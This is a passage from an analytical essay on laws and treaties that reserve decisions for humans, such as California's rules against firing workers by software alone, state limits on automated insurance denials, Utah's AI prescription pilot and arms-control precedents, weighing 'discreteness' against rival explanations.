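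The second set covered almost everything an employer decides, including pay, schedules, promotions and the assignment of tasks. Employers had to warn workers 30 days before first using software for any of these decisions, and could not use customer ratings as the software's only or main input.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that the bill applied to software that merely "assists" with a decision, however minor, and that the decisions it covered included scheduling. This is the boundary problem from an employer's point of view. It also objected to treating contractors like employees.

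Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He criticised its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and argued that the limit on customer ratings would remove a way to reward good workers. He shared McNerney's concern about dismissals, but first wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked. He did not object to the bill's definition of a dismissal. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach". McNerney promised a new proposal "without undue burdens on businesses" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

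### The law of September 2026

McNerney's second attempt, Senate Bill 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Legislators narrowed it before introducing it and again during the summer. The table draws on the Senate's analysis of SB 7, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), which describes the June version, and the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

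| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that software may not make alone | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| Human's task if the employer relied primarily on software | Review the output and other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the data behind the output |
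| If the human can't corroborate the output | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Notice before using the software | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on customer ratings | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on predicting workers' behaviour for employment decisions | No | Yes | No |

The signed law is clearly narrower, but the decisions it reserves for humans hardly changed. McNerney dropped most of the duties attached to schedules, pay and other everyday decisions but kept the rule on firing. He also kept the definition of the software, including the word "assist", which had bothered employers. This supports the discreteness argument, because the bill became acceptable once it dealt mainly with two kinds of decision that employers could recognise, even though no one had settled which software counts.

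Even the opponents' statement supports this. In June 2026 they wrote that they "appreciate concerns" about employers dismissing people solely on the basis of automated tools, but that the bill was "not tailored to those scenarios". They disputed the bill's breadth and costs but accepted, at least in public, that firing by software alone was a problem.

The treatment of contractors is harder to explain this way. Shutting a driver out of an app is at least as discrete as a dismissal, since the company does it at a recorded moment and it ends the driver's work. Software is also most likely to act alone in these decisions, as in the Amsterdam case about Uber's drivers. Legislators still removed deactivation. Uber had opposed both bills and Lyft the second, and the coalition had complained that including contractors would make them more expensive for small businesses to use. Cost seems to explain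 this change better than any difficulty in finding the decision.

Newsom's change of mind also had other causes. He had asked to see how the privacy agency's rules worked in practice, but employers don't have to comply with its rules on automated decisions until January 2027, so he signed SB 947 without that evidence. He signed it on his last day to act on bills before leaving office, a few weeks before the midterm elections, and used the occasion to criticise President Trump for not regulating AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026).

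### Relying "solely" or "primarily" on software

Suppose software in a warehouse counts how many items each employee scans per hour and recommends firing one of them after three slow weeks. A manager who accepts the recommendation without looking further breaks the rule against relying solely on software.

If the manager opens the scanning records and sees the same three slow weeks, the dismissal is probably legal, because the law allows a human to corroborate a decision with the data that produced it. This check would show whether the software had confused the worker with another employee, but not whether her scanner was faulty, because the fault would affect both the records and the recommendation. The June version required an independent investigation, which might have led someone to ask her about it.

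A manager could also say that the recommendation was only one of several considerations. The employer would then not have to provide corroboration or notify the worker. Legislators didn't define "primarily" or say what counts as discipline. Many employers give a point for each late arrival and dismiss people who collect enough of them. If software awards the points, each one might be a disciplinary decision or just a record of when the worker arrived.

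Once someone has shown that an employer used software to make the decision, the law requires the employer to show that it did not rely primarily on the software, or that it followed the rules. This makes breaches easier to prove, but a dismissed worker is most likely to learn about the software from the written notice, which only employers that admit to relying primarily on it have to send. Applicants in Europe have a similar difficulty under Article 22.

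She can't sue under the law herself, but she can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate. A public prosecutor may also bring a case. The penalty is $500 per violation. When legislators costed SB 7, the commissioner's office expected to need at least $603,000 in the first year, and more if it received over "a few dozen" complaints annually, in a state with nearly 17 million employees. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

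Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with job applications. In the survey, 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12 per cent of all managers surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. The survey is weak evidence of how often software fires people, because the decisions included raises as well as layoffs.

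On the same day, Newsom signed a law against workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer emotions, with an exception for safety, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Like the French ban on personality profiles in court, this law limits one kind of software without defining the decision it might affect. An employer can tell more easily whether a tool infers emotions than whether a manager relied "primarily" on a score.

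### Refusals by health insurers

American health insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment because they consider it medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, signed in 2024 and effective from January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may decide that a treatment is unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation.

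Software can still approve requests by itself, since the ban covers only refusals, delays and changes. It can also sort requests, summarise records and suggest a refusal to the clinician. The rule on medical necessity doesn't cover claims that an insurer refuses for other reasons, such as missing paperwork or a treatment that the policy excludes.

Four more states passed laws in 2025, and they drew the line in different places:

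- Maryland forbids software to deny, delay or modify care.
- Nebraska forbids insurers to use an algorithm as the *sole* basis for doing so on medical grounds.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally, using independent judgment.
- Texas forbids the companies that review claims to use automated systems to make a refusal "wholly or partly", though it lets them use software for administrative support and to detect fraud.

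The Texas rule is the broadest as written. It may cover a reviewer who refuses a claim after reading a program's recommendation, because the program could count as having partly made the refusal. Legislators in a state that is generally friendly to business therefore accepted a limit on steps before the final decision, which is unexpected under the discreteness argument. The exception for administrative support may weaken the rule, because sorting claims into "approve" and "look closer" could count as administration.

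The best evidence on whether insurers keep such commitments predates these laws. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the code for a test or procedure with the codes for illnesses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. When the codes didn't match, the system put the claim on a list for refusal, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

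That totals about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology and sped up payment for routine tests, and that patients had already received the care.

At the time, California already allowed only a physician or other competent clinician to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. The signatures met the letter of such a rule, regardless of what the doctors had read. Each refusal had a named doctor, a date and a record, so it passed three of the five tests of discreteness. It failed the other two because there were far too many refusals for a doctor to think about each one, and because the outcomes depended heavily on the list of codes and hardly at all on which doctors signed.

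SB 1120 improves on the older rule here, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Outsiders can't easily tell whether insurers comply. A patient who is refused gets a letter, can appeal and, in California, can ask for an independent medical review. The review may correct the refusal, but it doesn't show how long the first clinician spent on it. Insurers' computers may record that time, so a regulator could learn more from the logs than from any policy document. Texas allows its insurance commissioner to audit the use of automated systems at any time.

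State insurance laws also have a limited reach. Most Americans insured through a private employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state rules.

### Clinical judgment in California

In 2026, California lawmakers tried to reserve something much less discrete for humans, the judgment of licensed health professionals. CalChamber (2026) described the original version of Assembly Bill 1979 as a ban on AI tools in health care. The chamber moved from opposed to neutral after legislators removed most of the bill's oversight duties and replaced its liability provisions. The amended bill bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026).

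Judgment does not happen at an identifiable moment. A nurse in an emergency department may follow a program's ranking of patients a hundred times in a row because the program is right or because she has stopped thinking about it, and an observer could not tell which. AB 1979 became law despite this difficulty, and its history suggests that a vague rule reserving judgment to people can pass once it imposes little burden. That is close to what opponents of the discreteness argument would predict.

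### Prescription renewals in Utah

Few everyday decisions are as discrete as a prescription, which a licensed person issues on a specific date and the pharmacy records. Even so, Utah began a pilot programme in January 2026 in which AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

Utah created an AI office in 2024 that can sign agreements with companies and temporarily relax particular state rules. Under one such agreement, the company Doctronic offers prescription renewals for $4. Its program checks that the patient is in Utah, looks up earlier prescriptions and asks the sort of questions a doctor would ask. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a human. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes injections, drugs for attention disorders and painkillers prone to misuse.

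Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the program acted alone. This check is useful but small, since the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals. Doctronic also told regulators that its program had agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases rather than renewals, and the company supplied the data itself.

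Utah's pilot counts against a simple version of the discreteness argument, in which a clear final act is enough to keep a decision human. Lawmakers can exempt a clearly defined act as easily as they can ban it, and in Utah the clarity, if anything, made the act easier to hand over. Officials could list the drugs, exclude the risky ones and say exactly when the program may act, which would have been much harder for "clinical judgment".

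Defenders of the argument can reply that a renewal is a minor decision, because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Doctors also renew prescriptions constantly, and many approve them from a list with little thought. In both respects, renewing a prescription is more like Cigna's refusals than an order to launch a missile. A pilot that let AI choose the first drug for a new patient would be a stronger counterexample.

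The reply doesn't explain why states have been reserving insurance denials for humans while Utah relaxed the rule on prescription renewals, since denials are also frequent and often minor. The difference may depend on who gains. Patients are pleased to get a quick renewal, but those whose insurer refuses treatment are angry and may complain to a legislator. Doctors' interests are more mixed. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the head of the American Medical Association warned that AI without physicians' input carries serious risks for patients.

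### General laws on automated decisions

Colorado's legislators tried in 2024 to regulate a wide range of decisions with one law. Their AI Act applied to software that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision about someone's education, job, loan, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or government services. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the software's effects and explain unfavourable decisions. People could have appealed those decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The act therefore promised human review after the decision, on request, much like the safeguards in the GDPR.

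Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care, but people can still ask for a human to reconsider some decisions.

California legislators put the state's equivalent, Assembly Bill 1018, on hold in 2025, shortly after they passed SB 7, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* (2025).

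In Virginia, a closer comparison, the same governor rejected a broad bill and accepted a specific one in the same session. On 24 March 2025 Glenn Youngkin vetoed House Bill 2094, a general bill on consequential decisions similar to Colorado's law, because he thought it would hold back business and innovation. Nine days later the bill on criminal justice decisions became law with his amendments. But the broad bill would have put duties on private companies, while the specific one affected only public officials and required very little of them, so this difference in burden alone might explain his choice.

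### What passed and what failed

| Measure | Decision covered | How discrete | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 7, 2025 | Dismissal and discipline, with notice duties for most decisions at work | Mixed | CalChamber and other employers, Uber | Vetoed |
| California SB 947, 2026 | Dismissal and discipline | High for dismissal, lower for discipline | Employers, Uber, Lyft | Law, from July 2027 |
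| California SB 1120, 2024 | Medical refusals by insurers | High on paper, but very frequent | Some insurers | Law |
| Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas, 2025 | Medical refusals by insurers | High on paper, but very frequent | Some insurers | Law |
| California AB 1979, 2026 | Clinical judgment | Low | CalChamber, until amended | Law, after cuts |
| Utah pilot, 2026 | Prescription renewals | High on paper, but frequent and low in weight | Doctors' groups voiced concern | Rule relaxed |
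| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Consequential decisions in general | Low | Technology companies, with doubts from the governor | Postponed, then replaced |
| California AB 1018, 2025 | Consequential decisions in general | Low | Business groups | Put on hold |
| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | Consequential decisions in general | Low | Business groups | Vetoed |

Measures that named a particular decision did better than general ones. Legislators passed every measure in the table on dismissals or medical refusals, although Newsom vetoed the first one on dismissals. None of the three general measures took effect as written. However, the table covers only prominent bills, five of its nine rows come from California, and the general measures would also have imposed costs on far more businesses.

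The comparison between SB 7 and SB 947 is more informative because the author, the governor and most of the opponents stayed the same. But McNerney removed both the vague duties and the expensive ones, and these were mostly the same duties. The one clear exception is deactivation, a discrete decision that he dropped from the bill, and employers of contractors had an obvious financial reason to want it removed.

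## Discreteness against the rival explanations

SB 947 is hard to interpret because its vague duties were mostly also the expensive ones. The whole argument has the same problem, because the decisions that are easiest to point to are often also cheap to leave to humans.

### Seven cases scored

The table rates seven decisions on the five indicators of discreteness, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". The last three columns show what happened to the attempts to reserve each decision for humans.

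| Decision | One authoriser | One moment | Record | Few repetitions | Weight | Score | Adopted | Precise | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4.5 | Yes, by six of nine nuclear-armed states | For the order, but not the steps before it | Never tested |
| Choosing targets in war | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | 1 | No | Only in describing the weapons | No rule to keep |
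| Ruling in court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 4 | Yes | For the ruling, but rarely the steps before it | Mostly unknown |
| Scoring people for loans, jobs or benefits | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | 2.5 | Yes | Disputed, though clearer since SCHUFA | At least one court found a breach |
| Dismissing workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 4 | Yes, in California | Partly | Not yet in force |
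| Refusing to pay for treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | Yes, in five US states | Fairly | Doubtful before the new laws, unknown since |
| Renewing prescriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | No, Utah relaxed its rule | Yes | Lifted for about 190 drugs |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The nuclear order gets only half a point for weight because a president's "yes" adds much less than a "no".

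The two ends of the scale fit the discreteness argument. The middle fits less well, because the EU has restricted automated scoring since 1995, even though a prescription renewal is easier to identify as a distinct decision. The last column has too few entries to support any claim about which commitments people keep.

### Other explanations for the nuclear pledge

The discreteness argument is about promises between parties who distrust each other, and only the first two rows involve such promises. With only two cases, any property that differs between them explains the outcome equally well, and several properties differ.

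| Condition | Ordering nuclear use | Choosing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from automating it | Small | Large |
| States that have to agree | Nine | 128 in the CCW |
| Existing taboo | Strong, against any nuclear use | Weak, since many navies already use automatic defences |
| Checking compliance | Nearly impossible | Nearly impossible |
| How often it comes up | Not since 1945 | Daily in a war |
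| Forum rules | None, as any leader can make a statement | Consensus, so one state can block a rule |

Every condition except the ability to check compliance favours the nuclear pledge, whether or not the order is a single act. A leader who lets a machine order a nuclear strike gives up control of the most serious decision a government can make. The main attraction would be certain retaliation after a surprise attack, which states with missile submarines can get in other ways, as Britain does with its sealed letters. An autonomous drone, by contrast, is useful every day because it can keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

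Rarity is also one of the five indicators, so counting it as a rival explanation means removing its column from the first table. The nuclear order then scores 3.5, the same as a dismissal or a court ruling.

The nuclear record shows that the number of parties and the forum can't be the whole explanation. The clear pledge of 2024 and the vague understanding of 2026 involved the same two governments and no consensus rule, and the State Department removed the nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration although no government could have vetoed it. The other rival explanations, value, taboo and rarity, are much harder to rule out because the nuclear case has all three.

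### Conditions for successful arms control

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) covers many more cases. It lists more than 40 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and groups the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree.

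Military value matters most in their account. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons. Yet governments have mostly stopped using chemical weapons in war, while the nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons because nothing else is as effective.

By these standards, a ban on machines ordering nuclear strikes looks promising. States would give up something horrifying that few of them want. Only a few states have to agree, and they can easily comply by not building the system. Verification is the weak point, since Scharre and Lamberth think an adversary probably couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command. Of these conditions, only the clear rule relates to discreteness.

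The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Sean Watts studied which weapons resist regulation. Crootof (2015) found eight traits that successful bans tend to share. The weapon causes needless suffering, harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, isn't very effective, and has substitutes. The ban is clear and narrow, builds on earlier rules, has public support, and attracts enough committed states. She observed that most failed bans dealt with extremely effective weapons that had no substitutes.

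Scharre and Lamberth summarise Watts's list as six factors: a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. None of them concerns how clearly negotiators can describe what they are banning. If Watts is right, discreteness would matter little for weapons bans, although his list was not about reserving decisions for humans.

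Crootof gives clarity a larger role for three reasons. When a rule is clear, states know what they are giving up when they sign, they are less likely to spend money on related weapons, and others can usually see when they break the rule. States that make the nuclear pledge know what they are giving up, but others can't usually see when they break it. Crootof expected violations to be hard to see with autonomous weapons too, and cited conflicting reports about the autonomy of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun.

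She also suggested that a ban on autonomous weapons might depend most on how narrowly negotiators define them. A broad definition would cover weapons that armies already rely on, so states would refuse to sign. A very narrow one would attract signatures but might ban almost nothing. This boundary problem is a reason to doubt that value and discreteness are entirely separate explanations, because the more useful the weapons are, the harder states will argue about where the boundary lies.

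Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a specific agreement was unlikely soon, mainly because states were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has reduced that uncertainty, but the main opponents of a treaty have not softened their position. Growing evidence that the weapons work has probably made these opponents less willing to give them up.

### How clear rules fare

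The best support for the discreteness argument in this literature is that total bans succeed more often than partial rules. Scharre and Lamberth's list includes three attempts to regulate how states used a weapon. The rules on submarines and landmines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed success. Bans on poison, expanding bullets and blinding lasers mostly held.

Discreteness doesn't always predict whether a commitment holds. The Soviet Union and the United States kept to several complicated missile treaties, probably because only two parties had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. A clear line can also be in the wrong place. In 1899, governments banned gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without violating the ban's wording. The narrow nuclear pledge has a similar gap because it doesn't cover the steps before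 the order.

Lamberth and Scharre's later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, adds evidence on why states comply. It cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of this reaction gives states little reason to keep a pledge about nuclear orders, since the other side can't see who or what gives the orders. States will probably keep such a pledge only as long as they have no wish to break it.

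### The ban on blinding lasers

During the negotiations on the original CCW, concluded in 1980, Sweden proposed banning blinding lasers. Other governments rejected the idea, partly because they feared that a ban would affect the lasers their armies used to measure distances and mark targets. In 1995 the parties adopted a ban on laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't cover blinding as a side effect of other laser uses, or "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily.

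Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no party had ever broken the ban on these lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* had presented that ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies had them. Crootof replied that dazzlers can often do the same job as blinding lasers, whereas nothing else can do what autonomous weapons do. She added her own factors to Watts's to make a list of twelve, and found that only public campaigning favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

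The basic idea of "no blinding lasers" was about as simple in 1980 as in 1995. Among other changes, negotiators had by 1995 found precise wording that let governments keep the lasers they valued. That wording helped because armies had to give up very little, so this case supports a rival explanation, that commitments succeed when they require little sacrifice, at least as much as it supports the discreteness explanation.

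The ban is also about what designers intended, which outsiders can't see. States can evidently keep a rule that is hard to check if they have little reason to break it.

### Landmines, 1980 to 2026

A 1980 CCW protocol allowed armies to lay landmines but required them to keep the mines away from civilians, for example by marking minefields. Many armies ignored this, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty promised "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1980 rules unsuccessful and the treaty generally successful. The weapon was the same, so the treaty's simpler rule looks like the reason it did better.

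The comparison has two weaknesses. States chose whether to join the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China never did. The treaty's line is also less simple than it sounds, because members can still lay anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth explain that the drafters put the complicated exceptions in the definitions and kept the promise itself short.

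That technique suggests that drafters can write a clear promise even about something with no natural boundary, which matters for the discreteness argument. Negotiators in Geneva could try "never use autonomous weapons" and put the exceptions in the definition, although Crootof's worry about definitions that ban almost nothing would then apply. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws the opposite lesson from the history of landmines, using the revised CCW protocol of 1996 to argue that rules on use would probably work better than a ban.

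The treaty also shows the effect of forum rules. When the CCW's parties discussed landmines in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, and any party could block one. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 signed the treaty in December 1997. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but probably without the states whose weapons worry them most.

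Then the members' circumstances changed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, cited that border and how Russia fights, but promised not to use the mines in peacetime, the Russian news outlet RBC (2026) reported. Finland is moving to restart production and plans to make a million mines, according to Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026). Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and making munitions, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*.

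This is the strongest evidence for the value explanation, because the treaty's wording didn't change. Anti-personnel mines are just as easy to identify in Finland as in Portugal, but far more useful to an army that expects a Russian invasion. Evidently, a clear rule doesn't hold states once they badly want what it prohibits.

Clarity may still have affected how the five governments abandoned their commitment. They gave formal notice and left, whereas a government that had promised only "appropriate restraint" with mines could have started laying them and claimed to be complying. Ukraine, which is at war, says it has suspended the treaty. Canada and the UN say the treaty doesn't allow this, and they can say so confidently because the text is clear.

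### Limits on nuclear tests

Governments have applied both kinds of limit that Schelling compared to nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests at or below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size.

The 150-kiloton limit was arbitrary. Each side also had to estimate the size of the other's tests from shock waves in the ground, so a test just under the limit was hard to tell from one just over it. American officials alleged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990. But both governments had said they would respect the limit in the meantime, and they broadly seem to have done so. An arbitrary limit can evidently work between two parties that watch each other closely.

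The 1996 test ban has never entered into force, because states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. From its signing until 2022, when Scharre and Lamberth judged test limits generally successful, only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed, openly tested. So governments failed to make a limit of zero tests binding, but most of them kept to it anyway.

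A ban on all nuclear tests is easier to verify than a 150-kiloton limit, which supports the discreteness argument. But the states that have tested since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature were also the ones with the most to learn from testing. By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, whereas India had carried out one, and Pakistan and North Korea none. Even a total ban leaves room for dispute over very small tests, because the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and American officials have accused Russia of carrying out such tests.

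### How much seven cases can prove

Five of the seven decisions in the first table have a commitment. The two without one, targeting and prescription renewals, have scores that add up to 4. Three of the 21 possible pairs of decisions have scores that add up to 4 or less. So if discreteness had no effect on whether governments adopt a commitment, a match at least this good would occur by chance one time in seven.

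Even a perfect match, with the two failures scoring lowest, would happen by chance one time in 21. That barely meets the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance, so seven cases could hardly have settled the question.

The figure of one in seven is also generous, because it assumes that the scores are right. Targeting gets 1 point if the decision is the whole chain from sensor to weapon. A scorer who took the decision to be the release of the weapon could find one authoriser, one moment and a record, and give it 3.5. The two failures would then have a combined score of 6.5. Eight of the 21 possible pairs score that or less, so chance alone would produce a match at least this good 38 per cent of the time.

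Both ways of scoring are defensible, and people who know that the Geneva talks stalled will find it natural to choose the first. They may also find it natural to call a nuclear order a single act, although for years American presidents secretly let several commanders give one. Scharre and Lamberth's judgments are open to the same doubt, because when they compared how clear the rules were, they knew that the ban on gas had mostly held and that the ban on bombing "undefended" cities had failed. The word "undefended" may have seemed clear enough to delegates in 1907.

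The cases aren't independent either. EU lawmakers drew on French law, and American legislators copy each other's bills, so counting each row as a separate case probably overstates the evidence.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from decisions for which discreteness and value predict different results. The next table sorts some examples by both.

| | Little to gain from automating | Much to gain from automating |
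|---|---|---|
| **Single act** | Nuclear order: six states have pledged | Firing at an incoming missile: no promise. Renewing prescriptions: rule relaxed. Shutting a driver out of an app: dropped from California's bill. Refusing to pay for treatment: laws in five states |
| **Process of many steps** | Going to war: a vague oral understanding in 2026 | Choosing targets: no rule |

Firing at an incoming missile is probably the best example of a single act that is valuable to automate. A warship officer can give the order at one moment, the ship can log it, and most crews will rarely face a real attack. But the missile may arrive before a person can react, so navies let the defensive system fire by itself. Crootof noted that no one seems to object to such purely defensive uses, as the value explanation predicts.

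A second example is North Korea, whose 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. The launch order is as discrete there as in the United States, but a government that fears losing its leader in the first minutes of a war has more to gain from automating it. This evidence is weak, because the law may only mean that officers would launch without waiting for orders, and because North Korea rejects most arms control anyway.

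Insurers' refusals are the exception in the same column, since five states reserved them for clinicians even though automating them saves time. Pressure from patients and doctors may explain this, which would fit the role Crootof gives to public concern.

The decision to go to war is a good candidate for the opposite combination, a process with many steps that nobody gains much by automating. Leaders, legislators and generals make it over weeks or months, and a program that made it faster would be of little use to most of them. The value explanation predicts that governments will readily promise to keep it in human hands, while the discreteness argument predicts that they will struggle to say what they have promised. The understanding between Trump and Xi on "major military actions" fits both predictions, but it is a single case.

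### A blind study

A proper test would need many more cases and scorers who didn't know the outcomes. American state legislatures could supply them, since they consider many bills on automated decisions and publish the drafts. A study could work like this:

1. Collect every clause that would reserve a decision for humans, including those in bills that died in committee.
2. Write a short description of how people make each decision, without naming the bill, the state, the year or the result.
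3. Ask one group of scorers to rate each description on the five indicators, and a second group to estimate what companies or agencies would save by automating the decision.
4. Ask a third group to rate how precise the clauses are, without seeing the other scores.
5. Publish the predictions and the method of analysis before comparing any scores with the outcomes.

At least two people should score each decision so that the researchers can measure how often the scorers agree. If they often disagree about whether a decision is a single act, the concept is too loose to be a useful predictor. Scorers might also recognise a well-known bill from its description, so the researchers should ask whether they did and repeat the analysis without those cases.

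The sample would have to be large, because most bills fail. If 20 per cent of clauses on discrete decisions became law, against 10 per cent of the others, the researchers would need about 200 clauses of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. They would need more to separate the effect of discreteness from that of value, or if many of the clauses were copies of one another.

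Such a study would reveal little about promises between rival states, which are too rare to sample. For those, researchers could write down predictions before the next result is known. The experts on autonomous weapons are due to report to the CCW's parties in 2028, and the value and boundary explanations lead to different predictions about whether Russia and the United States would then accept a precisely worded ban on weapons that target people.
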